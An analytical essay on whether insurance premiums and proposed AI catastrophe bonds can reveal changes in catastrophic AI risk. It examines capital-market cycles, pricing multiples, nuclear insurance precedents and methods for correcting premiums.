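The proposal also includes a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score for each developer's safety practices. A developer with a poor score would pay a surcharge on top of a base rate. This would reward safer companies but make the price harder to interpret. If a formula ties the surcharge to the index, a rise in one developer's payments shows only that its score got worse. Investors' own opinion would be reflected in the base rate when the bond was issued, and later in its trading price.

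The proposers assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year. They add four to six times that amount as a reward for investors, because the risk is new and hard to model, which gives a yearly payment of 10–14%. Their stated multiple of 4–6 counts only the reward, and the whole payment is 5–7 times the expected loss. For the same expected loss, Lane and Mahul's formula gives a whole payment of about 4.7 times in a hard market, when capital is scarce, so the proposed bond would pay more than natural catastrophe bonds did even in those conditions.

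The proposers then estimate the size of the market from what developers could afford. Five developers paying $10 million each would provide $50 million a year, enough to support about $350–500 million of collateral. The proposers call this a minimum and think regulation and wider participation could raise the total to $3–5 billion.

They do not derive the 2% from a model or record of losses, so the 10–14% is a price they consider plausible rather than one investors have accepted. It is somewhat above Trout's 6–10%, and the difference could reflect full collateral, a different set of covered harms or simply the roughness of both guesses.

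### What a failed sale would show

The proposers argue that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk of an AI catastrophe might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

The claim is partly right, because investors who think a disaster is likely will refuse a bond that pays too little for that risk. A failed sale should therefore raise our estimate of the risk somewhat. The size of the increase depends on how often such a sale would fail even if the risk were as low as assumed.

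Suppose we start with a 20% belief that the risk is much higher than 2%, and that the sale would fail 80% of the time if it were. If the sale would otherwise fail only 10% of the time, a failure raises our belief to 67%. If it would otherwise fail half the time for unrelated reasons, a failure raises our belief only to 29%.

A bond can fail to sell because capital is scarce, whatever the risk it covers. If a hurricane bond had failed to sell during the 2008 financial crisis, investors would have learned very little about hurricanes from it. An AI bond could fail for the same reason, particularly if hurricane bonds were paying unusually well at the time.

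This explanation would be weaker at the end of 2026, because alternative capital was plentiful and the proposed bonds would need only about 0.3% of it. That abundance would also make a successful sale less reassuring, since investors with too much money and falling returns elsewhere might accept a low return for a risk they barely understood. A bond also needs only enough buyers to sell out, and these will tend to be the most optimistic investors.

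Even if capital were plentiful, investors would still be unfamiliar with AI risk. Investors in hurricane bonds already have models to consult, but buyers of an AI bond would have to learn a new risk for a small first issue. Trout and colleagues point out that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and that developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Investors may also suspect that the developers keenest to sell the bonds have the most to hide, and might refuse to buy for that reason without believing that AI in general is more dangerous. Trout and colleagues conclude that the bonds can't replace inspecting and measuring the risk, which is the service AIUC sells.

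Losses on the bond would also probably coincide with a fall in AI shares, as the proposers acknowledge. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT, so a pension fund with ordinary American shares already has a large stake in AI. An AI catastrophe bond would add to the fund's losses in a year when its other investments were doing badly. The fund would reasonably ask for a higher return than on a hurricane bond with the same expected loss.

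The proposers see an opportunity here, because investors could hold the bond and bet against technology shares. But the hedge may cost more than the bond earns. Suppose a disaster would wipe out the bond and cut AI shares by 30%. An investor with $100 in the bond would need to bet against about $333 of AI shares to cover the loss. If those shares return 6% a year more than cash on average, the bet costs $20 a year, while the bond earns $10–14. Options that pay only in a crash might be cheaper, but their sellers also have to be paid for the risk of losing money in a crash.

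### How the supply of capital would enter an AI quote

Trout and colleagues sketch a formula for pricing AI cover, which in simplified form is:

premium = expected loss × adjustments for the system and its use × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The accumulation loading covers the risk that one cause produces many claims at once. The formula has no separate term for the state of the insurance market, so the effects of capital would be hidden in the loading and the profit margin. If the margin an insurer can obtain rises from 10% to 30%, the premium rises by 29% with no change in the AI system.

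Having few sellers usually pushes the price up, especially for large limits. Suppose five insurers each offer $50 million of cover, taking equal shares of the same loss, and estimate the expected loss at 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3% of the limit. If each charges four times its own estimate, a buyer who needs only $50 million can choose the most optimistic insurer and pay 4%. A buyer who needs $250 million has to use all five and pays 8% on average, including 12% to the most pessimistic. The larger policy costs twice as much per dollar of cover, even though the insurers' estimates of the risk are the same. With so few sellers, the price could also change a great deal if one left the market.

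A legal requirement to buy cover would strengthen this effect, because developers could not cut back on cover. Trout favours a mandate for catastrophic cover, and the bond's proposers suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount as a condition of a developer's licence.

Reinsurance prices can push the price of AI cover up or down. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers. If AI insurers did the same and passed on every change in cost, a 20% change in reinsurance prices would move AI premiums by about 10%. Falling property reinsurance prices would probably help lower AI quotes at the end of 2026, unless reinsurers treated AI as a special case. Managing general agents are more exposed to a reversal, because they can't sell anything if the insurers behind them withdraw. AI data centres, which Aon calls the insurance market's "biggest ever opportunity", may also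 compete for the same capital and raise the price of liability cover.

Competition for a new market pushes the price down. An insurer that sells early collects claims data its rivals lack, so it may accept a loss on its first policies. Trout and colleagues expect such data to go out of date within months, which weakens this motive, but an insurer might still accept the loss to win customers. Marsh's threat to move its clients also pushes the price down, since an insurer that drops an AI exclusion without raising its premium covers the AI risk for free.

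Insurers must hold capital against one correlated loss, which pushes the price up, probably by more than anything else on this list. Three companies provide over 80% of the AI models that businesses use, so a single fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't readily price a model provider's mistake that hits many customers at once.

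A simple portfolio shows why. An insurer sells 100 policies with limits of $10 million, each with a 2% chance a year of a full loss. In one case the losses are independent. In the other, half of each policy's risk comes from a shared model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing and triggering every policy. The insurer holds enough capital to pay claims in all but the worst year in 250, and its premium is expected claims plus the yearly cost of that capital:

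| | Independent losses | Half the risk from one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $20 million | $20 million |
| Capital needed | $70 million | $1,000 million |
| Premium if capital costs 8% a year | $25.6 million | $100 million |
| Premium if capital costs 10% a year | $27 million | $120 million |

The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the shared model raises the multiple from about 1.3 to 5. It also makes the premium far more sensitive to the cost of capital. A rise in that cost from 8% to 10% increases the first premium by about 5% and the second by 20%.

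Insurers can avoid most of this by excluding failures of the underlying model, which Trout and colleagues consider the most workable approach for now. The premium would then be lower and steadier, but it would reflect the customer's own mistakes and leave out the shared failure that worries insurers most.

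## How large would the capital effect be beside a change in AI risk?

A premium equals the expected loss times the multiple, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition:

change in log premium = change in log expected loss + change in log multiple

A doubling adds 0.69 to a natural logarithm and a halving subtracts 0.69, so opposite changes of the same size cancel. When the premium in the earlier example rose from $4 million to $10 million, its logarithm rose by 0.92, and any changes in the logarithms of the risk and the multiple that add up to 0.92 would explain the rise. The capital effect is a serious problem if the multiple usually moves about as much as the risk does, and a minor one if it moves much less.

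No one has published a price series for catastrophic AI cover, so the size of the capital effect has to be estimated from hurricane and earthquake cover, and the change in AI risk has to be assumed.

### The level of the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that an insurer quotes 12% of the limit for a year of catastrophic AI cover. This is the middle of the 10–14% that the proposers of an AI catastrophe bond assumed in AI Frontiers. The expected loss is 12% divided by the multiple, so it depends on which market supplies the multiple:

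| Source of the multiple | Expected loss if capital is plentiful | Expected loss if capital is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Froot's highest hurricane layer, 2005 and 2006 | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| Froot's earthquake cover above $20 billion, 2005 and 2006 | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Lane and Mahul's formula, soft and hard markets | 4.2% | 3.2% |

With the hurricane multiples of 1.4 and 6, the same quote could mean a total loss every 12 years or every 50. This range overstates the capital effect, because sellers also revised their estimates of hurricane risk after Katrina. The earthquake row is closer to a pure capital effect, but it comes from an extreme year. Lane and Mahul's formula is probably the best guide to an ordinary swing, because they fitted it to several years of bond sales. It changes the answer by only about a third.

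The formula works much less well for a low quote. It adds a capital charge that ranges from 2.2% of the limit in a soft market to 4.7% in a hard one, however small the risk is. If the quote were 3%, the expected loss would be 0.35% in a soft market and 0.04% in a middling one. In a hard market the formula would give no usable answer, because the capital charge alone is more than 3%. The premium for a very remote disaster therefore mostly pays for capital.

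The 6–10% that Trout heard from insurers is high enough to avoid this. In a middling market, the formula gives an expected loss of 1.3–3.0% a year for that range, assuming insurers would price AI cover the way investors price catastrophe bonds.

### A change from one year to the next

To tell whether a rise in the premium reflects a rise in risk, we need to know how much the multiple moves in a normal year. Guy Carpenter's index of American catastrophe reinsurance prices gives a rough idea. Insurance Insider reports a rise of about 15% by the middle of 2022, and Insurance Insider US reports one of 31.3% at the following January's renewals, evidently those of 2023 (*Guy Carp US property cat RoL index up 31.3% for 1.1 renewals*). Artemis reports falls of 6.7% in 2025 and 16% in 2026. The standard deviation of these four changes, in logarithms, is 0.20.

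Four years is a small sample, and these four were unusually turbulent. The index rose by about 108% from 2017 to 2024, so the changes in 2018–21 and 2024 must add up to about 38%. If those five rises were equal, the standard deviation over all nine years would be 0.12, and somewhat higher if they were unequal.

The index also tracks the rate on line, not the multiple. Insurance Insider US notes that higher retentions "significantly tempered" the 31.3% rise, so the multiple probably rose by more. The Swiss Re bonds that Lane and Mahul compare give the multiple directly, and its changes from 2003 to 2007 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 a year.

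A value of 0.2 is therefore reasonable for catastrophe reinsurance. AI cover has few sellers, so its price could swing more. A value of 0.5 is plausible for that market, but it is purely illustrative.

A common rule is to ignore a rise in the premium until it reaches two standard deviations, which would happen by chance about one year in 44. A rise in risk exactly that large would pass the test only half the time, because the multiple is as likely to fall as to rise in the same year. For about a five-in-six chance of noticing, the rise has to be three standard deviations:

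| Yearly standard deviation of the log multiple | Risk must grow this much in a year to reach two standard deviations | Growth needed for a five-in-six chance of noticing | Years until steady growth of 30% a year reaches two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | About 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2–3 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 4.5 times | About 15 |

The last column assumes that each year's change in the multiple is independent of the one before. Growth in risk then adds up in proportion to the number of years, while the noise from the multiple grows only with the square root of that number. In practice, price rises tend to follow one another. According to Artemis, the American index went up every year from its 2017 low until January 2025. Someone watching a premium over those years would have needed longer than the table implies to detect growth in risk,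 because a run of price rises looks just like it.

A falling multiple can also hide growth in risk. Suppose the expected loss on an AI contract rises by 30% while the multiple falls by 25%. The premium then falls by 2.5% (1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975), and a buyer would reasonably conclude that the risk had not changed.

The recent soft market was large enough to hide a moderate rise in AI risk. Artemis puts Guy Carpenter's global index 23% below its 2024 peak after the mid-2026 renewals. If the ratio of premium to expected loss on AI cover had fallen as far, a 30% rise in AI risk over those two years would have left the premium about the same. A doubling of the risk would still have raised it by about 54%. But AI insurers seem to be held back more by doubt about the risk than by lack of capital, so their ratio may not have fallen nearly as much.

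### What nuclear premiums revealed

Economists have tried before to infer the risk of a new technology from its insurance premiums. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, tried to estimate how often an accident would force an American utility to retire a reactor. They had little experience to go on, so they worked backwards from what insurers charged.

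Their method is easiest to follow for property insurance, which paid up to $300 million for damage to the reactor itself. A reactor's premium was $1.0–1.75 million a year. They took off 30% for expenses and assumed that 75% of the rest covered accidents that would use up the whole limit. That leaves $0.5–0.9 million, and dividing by $300 million gives one such accident every 330–570 reactor-years (years of running one reactor). After small adjustments for investment income and rising limits, and a similar calculation for liability insurance, they settled on about 1 in 400 reactor-years, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

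Trout contrasts this figure with the government's 1 in 20,000, which came from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's estimate of how often a reactor's core would melt.

Chernick and colleagues calculated a premium of only 1.1 to 1.7 times the expected loss, because they allowed for expenses but added nothing for bearing risk. They argued that insurers hardly needed a charge for risk, because a total loss on both policies would have cost American insurers about $230 million after foreign reinsurance, or about 4% of a year's profits for the companies they checked. The ordinary underwriting cycle was a bigger worry, since many insurers' profits had fallen by 40–50% within two years in its last trough.

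They may still have been wrong about the multiple. A higher one would make the accident rarer:

| Assumed multiple | Accident rate implied by the premiums | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 in 400 | 50 times higher |
| 5 | 1 in 1,400 | 14 times higher |
| 7 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times higher |
| 14 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times higher |
| 70 | 1 in 20,000 | The same |

We get the multiple of 7 by combining a factor of 5 for capital with their 30% for expenses. The government study gave a margin of error of a factor of five in either direction, so a multiple of 14 would bring the premiums just within its range. The multiple for catastrophe reinsurance stayed below 8 even after Hurricane Andrew, so a shortage of capital probably can't explain the whole gap.

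But part of the gap comes from comparing different events. An accident can ruin a reactor without melting its core, and the government study assumed that accidents causing major damage to the plant were much more common than the ones it examined. The premiums also date from 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident. By then, American reactors of the usual type had run for 517 reactor-years with one accident of this kind, so anyone could have estimated a rate of roughly 1 in 500 per reactor-year by counting.

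### Premiums from before the accident

Premiums set before Three Mile Island are a fairer test of insurers' foresight. Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, used them in 1973 at a licensing hearing for that plant. Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* describes his calculation. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first million dollars of liability cover, and less for each further million until the price levelled off at $1,000 per million above $40 million. Denenberg took off 42% for expenses and inferred that an accident large enough to reach the top of the cover would happen about once in 1,700 reactor-years.

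Wood applied the same method to an accident causing $25 million in damage claims, as Three Mile Island did. The premiums implied one such accident every 1,060 reactor-years, while the government study implied one every 33,000. Three Mile Island happened after about 500 reactor-years. If the true multiple was 5 instead of the 1.7 that Denenberg's method implies, the insurers' figure becomes about 1 in 3,100, which is still about ten times the government's rate. Both figures refer to the same amount of damage, and insurers set the price before the accident, so this is better evidence than the 1981 study that a large signal can remain despite an error in the multiple.

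The 1 in 1,700 figure is much weaker evidence. The manager of the insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million of cover. Insurers would presumably have charged that minimum even if they thought the accident would happen once in a million reactor-years, so the price shows only that they didn't think it much more likely than 1 in 1,700. Wood adds that insurers refused to sell more than $95 million of cover at any price, which leaves no premium to interpret for the largest accidents.

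Contract terms can distort the estimate even more than capital does. Two of the insurers Chernick and colleagues studied were mutuals, owned by the electricity companies they insured. These mutuals could refund premiums in good years and demand more after an accident. Depending on how they meant to use these powers, one mutual's premiums implied an accident every 277 to 2,173 reactor-years, and the other's implied one every 64 to 757. Trout would prefer AI developers to form a mutual, and its premiums would be just as hard to interpret.

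Later evidence on accident rates is mixed. The 1992 study that Trout cites supported the insurers. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) puts the chance of an event at least as costly as Three Mile Island at 50% within ten years. With roughly 400 reactors running worldwide, that is about one in 5,800 reactor-years, which lies between the two old estimates. But the industry had changed after Three Mile Island, so the 2015 figure doesn't show that insurers were wrong in 1981.

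The nuclear signal was visible partly because the insurers' capital was cheap. Property cover cost only 0.3–0.6% of the limit, since each insurer in the pool had a small share of the risk and plenty of other business. Investors in a catastrophe bond have to put up the full limit as collateral. By Lane and Mahul's formula, a bond that lost everything once in 400 years would pay 3.5% in a middling market, and one that lost everything once in 20,000 years would pay 2.9%. The formula may not be accurate for risks this remote, but it suggests that a fifty-fold difference in risk would change the price by only about a fifth, far less than a move from a soft market to a hard one would.

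### Unfamiliar risks and disagreement about AI

Insurers also charge extra for a risk they don't understand, and this charge is hard to measure. Chernick and colleagues noted that no theory could predict its size. Wood saw a sign of the extra charge in the nuclear premiums, which stopped falling above $40 million of cover even though larger accidents were presumably rarer.

The AI bond proposal allows a rough estimate of the charge for unfamiliarity. According to the proposal, catastrophe bonds usually pay about two to five times the expected loss, and more for new or poorly modelled risks. For an expected loss of 2%, Lane and Mahul's formula gives a payment of 7.6% in a market that is neither soft nor hard. The proposed AI bond would pay 10–14%, which is 32–85% more. An ordinary swing from a soft market to a hard one raises the price of the same risk by about 36%. The charge for unfamiliarity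 is therefore at least about as large as the capital effect, and may be twice as large.

The charge for unfamiliarity should also shrink as insurers gain experience. Suppose the multiple on AI cover falls from 6 to 3.8 over five years for this reason alone. The premium would then fall by about 9% a year if the risk stayed the same, and it would stay flat if the risk grew by nearly 10% a year. Capital swings can hide growth in risk for a few years and then exaggerate it, but a shrinking charge for unfamiliarity lowers the premium throughout.

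Estimates of AI risk differ by more than either of these capital effects. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate record) gave about a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 12%. These forecasts are several years old, and no insurer could cover such an event, but they show how far apart informed people can be. Converted to yearly risk, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about six, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary capital swing and about 2 for the shortage of 2006.

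A premium could help settle a sixfold disagreement about expected loss, provided the event is common enough for the expected loss to matter to the price. If one group thought the expected loss on an AI contract was 1% and another thought it was 6%, a market that was neither hard nor soft would price the contract at 5.2% or 16.9%, and an ordinary hard market could not raise the lower price to the higher one. But if their estimates were 0.03% and 0.18%, the prices would be 3.0% and 3.3%, and even a mild change in the market would hide the difference.

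### Level, trend and alarm

How much the capital effect matters depends on how the premium is used. It is usually not the largest source of error in judging the level of AI risk. At a quote of 12%, an ordinary swing in the capital effect changes the inferred expected loss by about a third, and uncertainty about the charge for unfamiliarity changes it by at least as much. The exception is insurance against remote disasters, because its price is mostly a charge for capital.

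The capital effect matters most when someone uses the premium to track a trend in risk. If insurers always charge double for an unfamiliar risk, that error largely cancels when we compare one year with the next, but a change in the multiple does not. AI risk might grow by 10–30% a year, which is about the size of the swings in catastrophe prices. If an AI premium had followed the market since 2024, it could easily have moved in the opposite direction to the risk.

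Capital matters less for an alarm, which needs to detect only large jumps, but it still causes mistakes. Suppose a regulator investigates whenever the price of AI cover doubles within a year. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 would produce such a jump by chance less than once in 3,000 years. But the price of American earthquake cover doubled in 2006 without a large American earthquake, so extreme swings are far more common than a bell curve implies.

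The same alarm could also miss a real doubling. If the risk doubled in a year when the multiple fell by 16%, as American catastrophe prices did in 2026, the premium would rise by only 68%. Lowering the threshold to 50% would catch that case, but the 76% rise in American catastrophe reinsurance prices as a whole in 2006 would also have set off the alarm. Much larger jumps are easier to interpret. Chicago's quote for war and terrorism cover after September 2001 was 56 times the old premium, and no shortage of capital on record has raised prices by nearly that much.

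## Can the capital effect be removed from a premium?

Dividing a premium by that year's multiple would remove the capital effect, but nobody publishes the multiple on AI cover each year. An outsider has to infer it, or at least its change since last year, from the market's past cycles, the price of another kind of cover, what rival developers pay, or the insurers' own estimates. Developers could also buy cover from a seller whose capital is stable, which would make the capital effect smaller.

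### Forecasting the cycle

If hard and soft markets took turns on a timetable, an analyst could work out where the market stands today and take the expected swing off the price. Economists usually look for a timetable with a second-order autoregression, an equation that predicts this year's result from the last two:

x(t) = c + a1 × x(t − 1) + a2 × x(t − 2) + error

Here x is a measure of insurers' profitability, such as the ratio of premiums to claims. A positive a1 carries a good year over into the next one, and a negative a2 pulls the market back the year after. If a1² + 4a2 is below zero, the pull is strong enough to make the market overshoot, and a shock sets off a wave that lasts

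period = 2π ÷ arccos(a1 ÷ (2√−a2))

With a1 = 0.9 and a2 = −0.4, a1² + 4a2 is −0.79 and the period is about 8 years, but the cycle fades quickly. If a shock lifts profits 10 points above normal, then by the equation they are 9 points above normal after one year, 4.1 after two and almost back to normal after three. They reach a low of about 1.6 points below normal in the fourth year, and the next peak, in year eight, is only 0.2 points above. So even if the equation is right, a shock is of little use for predicting the market more than three years later, and the cycle continues only if new shocks occur.

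Many studies have found coefficients of this kind. Boyer, Jacquier and Van Norden review them in *Are Underwriting Cycles Real and Forecastable?* (2012) before arguing against them. The best known, by Cummins and Outreville, covered 13 countries from 1957 to 1979 and found a cycle in ten of them, with a period of about six years in the United States. Later studies with longer data estimated the US period at closer to nine or ten years.

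The best recent support for a regular cycle comes from Hofmann and Sattarhoff (2023), in *Underwriting Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance*. They split the history of American loss ratios into waves of different lengths and found a hidden periodic component of 8–9 years. Marking the dates of catastrophes also improved their forecasts of quarterly results on data not used to fit the models. An analyst can mark a catastrophe only after it has struck, so this helps forecast results after a disaster but doesn't help predict when the next one will come.

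Boyer and colleagues fitted the equation to American data for 1967–2004 and got a1 = 0.94 and a2 = −0.40, which implies a cycle of 8.6 years. A slightly different version of the equation, which they think handles the long-run trend better, gave 10.9 years. The estimate of a2 has a standard error of about 0.17. With a1 at 0.94, the cycle disappears if a2 is above −0.22, so the estimate is only about one standard error from implying no cycle.

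The equation also produces cycles very easily. The pairs of coefficients for which shocks die out form a triangle with an area of 4, and the pairs that also produce a cycle take up 8/3 of it, so coefficients picked at random from the triangle would give a cycle two times in three. *Underwriting Apophenia and Cryptids* (Boyer and Owadally, 2015) compared this with 194 published estimates and found that 66% implied a cycle. The average period in those studies was 7.6 years, and random coefficients gave 7.5 years, excluding cycles longer than 30 years.

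Standard errors were available for 98 of these estimates. Of those, 69 implied a cycle, but only 21 passed a joint test on both coefficients, and 11 passed a stricter one. The tests were approximate because the original studies had not reported how the errors in the two coefficients were related.

The comparison with random coefficients is weaker evidence against cycles than it looks. Boyer and Owadally acknowledge that random coefficients have only a one in three chance of producing both a cycle and a positive a1, as the published studies did. Also, 21 passes out of 98 is more than luck should produce if no market had a cycle. Boyer and Owadally accept that cycles may exist in some lines, countries and periods, but not that anyone can predict them.

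A correction requires prediction, which Boyer and colleagues tested directly. They estimated the American underwriting cycle in eight ways, using only the data available up to each year from 1980, and forecast the change in the underwriting ratio one and two years ahead. Their benchmark was a plain regression on the ratio's own past values. Its typical one-year error was 4.42 points, against 4.32 to 5.37 for the eight cycle methods. Describing the past as a cycle therefore did not significantly improve the forecast, though past data may still be useful, since the benchmark relies on them too.

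The study's tests are weak at detecting cycles of a realistic size. In simulated data with a cycle about as strong as the one in the American figures, they detected it in only 4–11% of samples, and tests of this kind find a cycle about 5% of the time even when none exists. The best method detected much more persistent cycles in 90% of samples. So the study can't rule out a modest cycle. But an analyst can't subtract a cycle that is too faint to forecast, so for correcting a premium it makes little difference whether a modest cycle exists.

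Removing the capital effect is difficult partly because a cycle is much easier to see afterwards. Boyer and colleagues borrow an example from the study of recessions. In 1976 economists estimated that American output at the end of 1974 was 14% below its trend. They had revised this to 9% by 1979 and to 4% by 1994. Someone correcting an AI insurance quote for the cycle needs to know where the market stands now, before later years have made the trend clear.

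Mildenhall (2018), in *Where Is The Insurance Cycle?*, reached the same view from a longer record, the ratio of American insurance premiums to GDP since 1931. The second-order equation fitted the past very well, but its forecast was useless, and adding interest rates didn't improve it. In his view, prices and capacity do swing, sometimes violently, but not at regular intervals. He thought the barriers to new capital had almost entirely disappeared, which would have damped the swings after a catastrophe. The reinsurance market of January 2023 makes that look too optimistic for property cover.

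A regular cycle would still be hard to subtract, because the timing has to be right. If prices followed a perfect eight-year wave, subtracting a wave of the right size that ran 16 months early or late would leave an error as big as the original swing. With a two-year mistake, the error would be about 40% bigger than that swing. Hofmann and Sattarhoff's range of 8–9 years is narrow by the standards of this research, but an eight-year wave and a nine-year wave that start together are two years apart after two cycles.

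Theory doesn't establish the length of the cycle either. *Robust Investment-Driven Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which insurers distrust their own loss estimates and invest in financial markets. Its expected cycle is 69.5 years, compared with 9.6 years in an earlier model without those two features, using the same parameters.

Some researchers model the market as switching between two states instead of moving in waves. Wang, Major and colleagues (2010), in *U.S. Property-Casualty*, found that such a model simulated the American market better than an autoregression. Nanyang Business School (2018) describes a study by Feng and others with a similar result, which they took as support for Boyer's position. In the simplest version, the market has a fixed chance of leaving its current state each year. If a soft market has a 15% chance of ending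 each year, soft markets last between six and seven years on average, but one that has lasted six years is no more likely to end this year than one that began last year.

A two-state model fits the irregular record better than a regular cycle does. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2019) produced swings with no fixed frequency or size, in an artificial market where the industry as a whole lost money only in years with catastrophes. A two-state model could also help somewhat with a correction, because the analyst needs to know only the present state, not when it will next change. But identifying the state requires prices from outside the AI market. From AI quotes alone, a general rise in AI risk would look like the start of a hard market.

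An analyst could use current data on insurers' capital, interest rates and recent catastrophes instead of projecting the past forward. Browne and colleagues explained about 53% of the variation in the combined ratio this way, using 168 quarters of American data. Removing the explained part would shrink the typical swing from 6.4 points to about 4.4, which is useful but leaves about two thirds of the swing.

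The gain is smaller for a premium, because some of what the equation explains is bad luck, not the price of cover. A catastrophe, for example, raises the combined ratio by adding to claims. The equation also associates more capital with higher underwriting profits, so an analyst who applied it mechanically would mark AI premiums down when capital is plentiful. Removing the capital effect would require marking them up.

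All of these methods need decades of data. Boyer and colleagues could not determine the length of the cycle from 38 years of data, and explicit AI liability cover has existed for only about two years. The analyst would have to use the cycle from another line of insurance, but property and casualty prices have recently moved in opposite directions.

### Dividing by the price of an unrelated risk

Froot and O'Connell's method for studying hurricanes suggests a more direct correction. Hurricanes and earthquakes have nothing to do with AI, so if cover for them becomes more expensive relative to its expected loss, the reason is probably the supply of capital. Dividing the change in the AI price by the change in this reference price should leave the change in AI risk:

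change in AI risk = change in AI premium ÷ change in reference multiple

The year after Hurricane Katrina is the hardest test available. Imagine that AI cover had existed then, and that its price had doubled between 2005 and 2006. The multiples from Froot and three other measures of the same market give these answers:

| Reference | Rise in reference price | AI risk after the correction (1 = no change) |
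|---|---|---|
| Highest US hurricane layer | 4.3 times (1.4 to 6) | 0.47 |
| Cover for a second large US disaster | 3.4 times (1.4 to 4.8) | 0.58 |
| US earthquake layer above $15 billion | 2.1 times (1.7 to 3.5) | 0.97 |
| US catastrophe reinsurance, rate on line | 1.8 times | 1.14 |
| Swiss Re catastrophe bonds | 1.4 times (2.5 to 3.5) | 1.43 |
| Catastrophe reinsurance outside the US and Mexico, rate on line | 1.02 times | 1.96 |

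The same quote could mean that AI risk had halved, stayed the same or doubled. It would have had to rise more than 4.3 times to show higher AI risk against every reference in the table.

The hurricane multiple is clearly one of the worse references. Sellers had raised their estimates of hurricane risk by 2006, so dividing by it removes that increase from the AI price along with the capital effect. The earthquake layer is the most defensible choice on these grounds, but its sellers were under unusual strain, and AI insurers might not have been.

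A good reference has to cover a risk that has not changed, and its sellers have to draw on the same capital as the sellers of AI cover. These requirements are hard to meet together. Earthquake risk is steady, but the investors who bear it may never consider an AI policy. Cyber and liability insurers are much closer to the AI market, and some of them sell AI cover. But hackers now use AI, and courts that award more to injured plaintiffs would also award more to people harmed by AI, so the risk in those lines is not steady and is related to AI risk.

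A reference price from too remote a market can leave much of the capital effect in a premium, as the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks shows. Tucson airport expected its premium to double even without terrorism cover, while catastrophe bond spreads rose by roughly 7–36%. Dividing the doubled premium by that rise would have left an apparent increase of 47–87% in the airport's non-terrorism risks. Insurers did reassess some of those risks, but hardly by that much. The general hard market in commercial insurance explains the rest better, and catastrophe bond spreads reflected little of it.

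The correction also assumes that AI prices respond to capital as strongly as reference prices do. If the two multiples are equally volatile, dividing the AI multiple by the reference multiple reduces the noise only when their correlation is above one half. With a standard deviation of 0.2 a year for both, a correlation of 0.8 cuts the noise to about 0.13, but a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 0.24. The correlation is probably low for now, because AI insurers doubt their own estimates. If so, the 16% fall in American catastrophe prices in 2026 would make an unchanged AI quote look like a 19% rise in AI risk.

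An analyst could estimate the strength of the link from experience and remove only that share of the change, but collecting enough data would take a long time. If AI prices move by 0.2 a year for reasons of their own, four years of data would be enough to estimate the strength of the link with a standard error of 0.5, where 1 is a full response and 0 is none. If they move by 0.5 a year, the same precision would take about 25 years.

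Even with a perfect link, the reference contract must have an expected loss similar to that of the contract being corrected, because the price of remote risks swings more. By Lane and Mahul's formula, if a contract with a 5% expected loss were used to correct one with a 0.5% expected loss, risk would appear to rise by almost half between a soft market and a hard one, even if neither risk had changed.

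Data are the smaller problem. The best-known series is Guy Carpenter's index, but its method is commercially sensitive and not public, as *A simulation of the insurance industry* notes, so outsiders can't check how it treats a change in the underlying risk. Catastrophe bonds are a better source because their documents state an expected loss.

### Comparing developers with one another

In any one year, the state of the market affects every developer that buys AI cover from the same insurers. If the premium is the expected loss times a common multiple, dividing one developer's rate by another's cancels the multiple. A developer that pays 12% of its limit would then have one and a half times the expected loss per dollar of limit of a developer that pays 8%, whatever the price of capital that year.

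Insurance prices carry this kind of information. According to *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles*, differences in predicted claims explain much of the variation in premiums between regions and classes of customer at a given time. The nuclear insurance pool's ranking of plants, which agreed with the regulator's reports, is a closer precedent.

Lane and Mahul's formula adds a fixed charge for capital to every contract, so dividing one premium by the other no longer removes the capital effect exactly. Under this formula, the 12% and 8% quotes imply expected losses of 4.2% and 2.5% in a soft market, and of 3.2% and 1.4% in a hard one. The riskier developer is therefore 1.7 times as risky as the other in a soft market and 2.2 times as risky in a hard one. The difference in expected loss is about 1.7 percentage points in both markets, because subtraction removes the fixed charge.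 Subtraction is the better method if the formula is right, and division is better if the same multiple applies to all contracts, though both methods rank the same developer as riskier.

American home insurance shows how far either method can go wrong. In Keys and Mulder's data, the premium gap between riskier and safer places nearly tripled from 2017 to 2024, and grew from 13% to 22% of the average premium, although the measured risk stayed the same. Some of the widening came from reinsurance, which insurers need more of in riskier places. Similarly, the premium of the AI developer most exposed to a single catastrophic failure could rise relative to other developers' premiums without any change in risk, because its insurer needs the most capital.

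The developers being compared also have to buy from equally strong insurers. Strong insurers charge more than weak ones for the same coverage, so developers with different insurers would pay different prices for reasons unrelated to their systems. The policies also need the same limits, exclusions and attachment points. Ordinary insurers sort thousands of customers into classes, but there are perhaps five large AI developers, and each negotiates its own terms. A developer with a bigger budget or a better broker might therefore pay less for the same risk.

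The method's main limitation is that it measures only relative risk. If a new technique made every frontier system twice as dangerous, all the premiums would rise together and the ratios between them would stay the same. The method cancels the general level of AI risk along with the multiple, and that level is what governments and the public most want to know.

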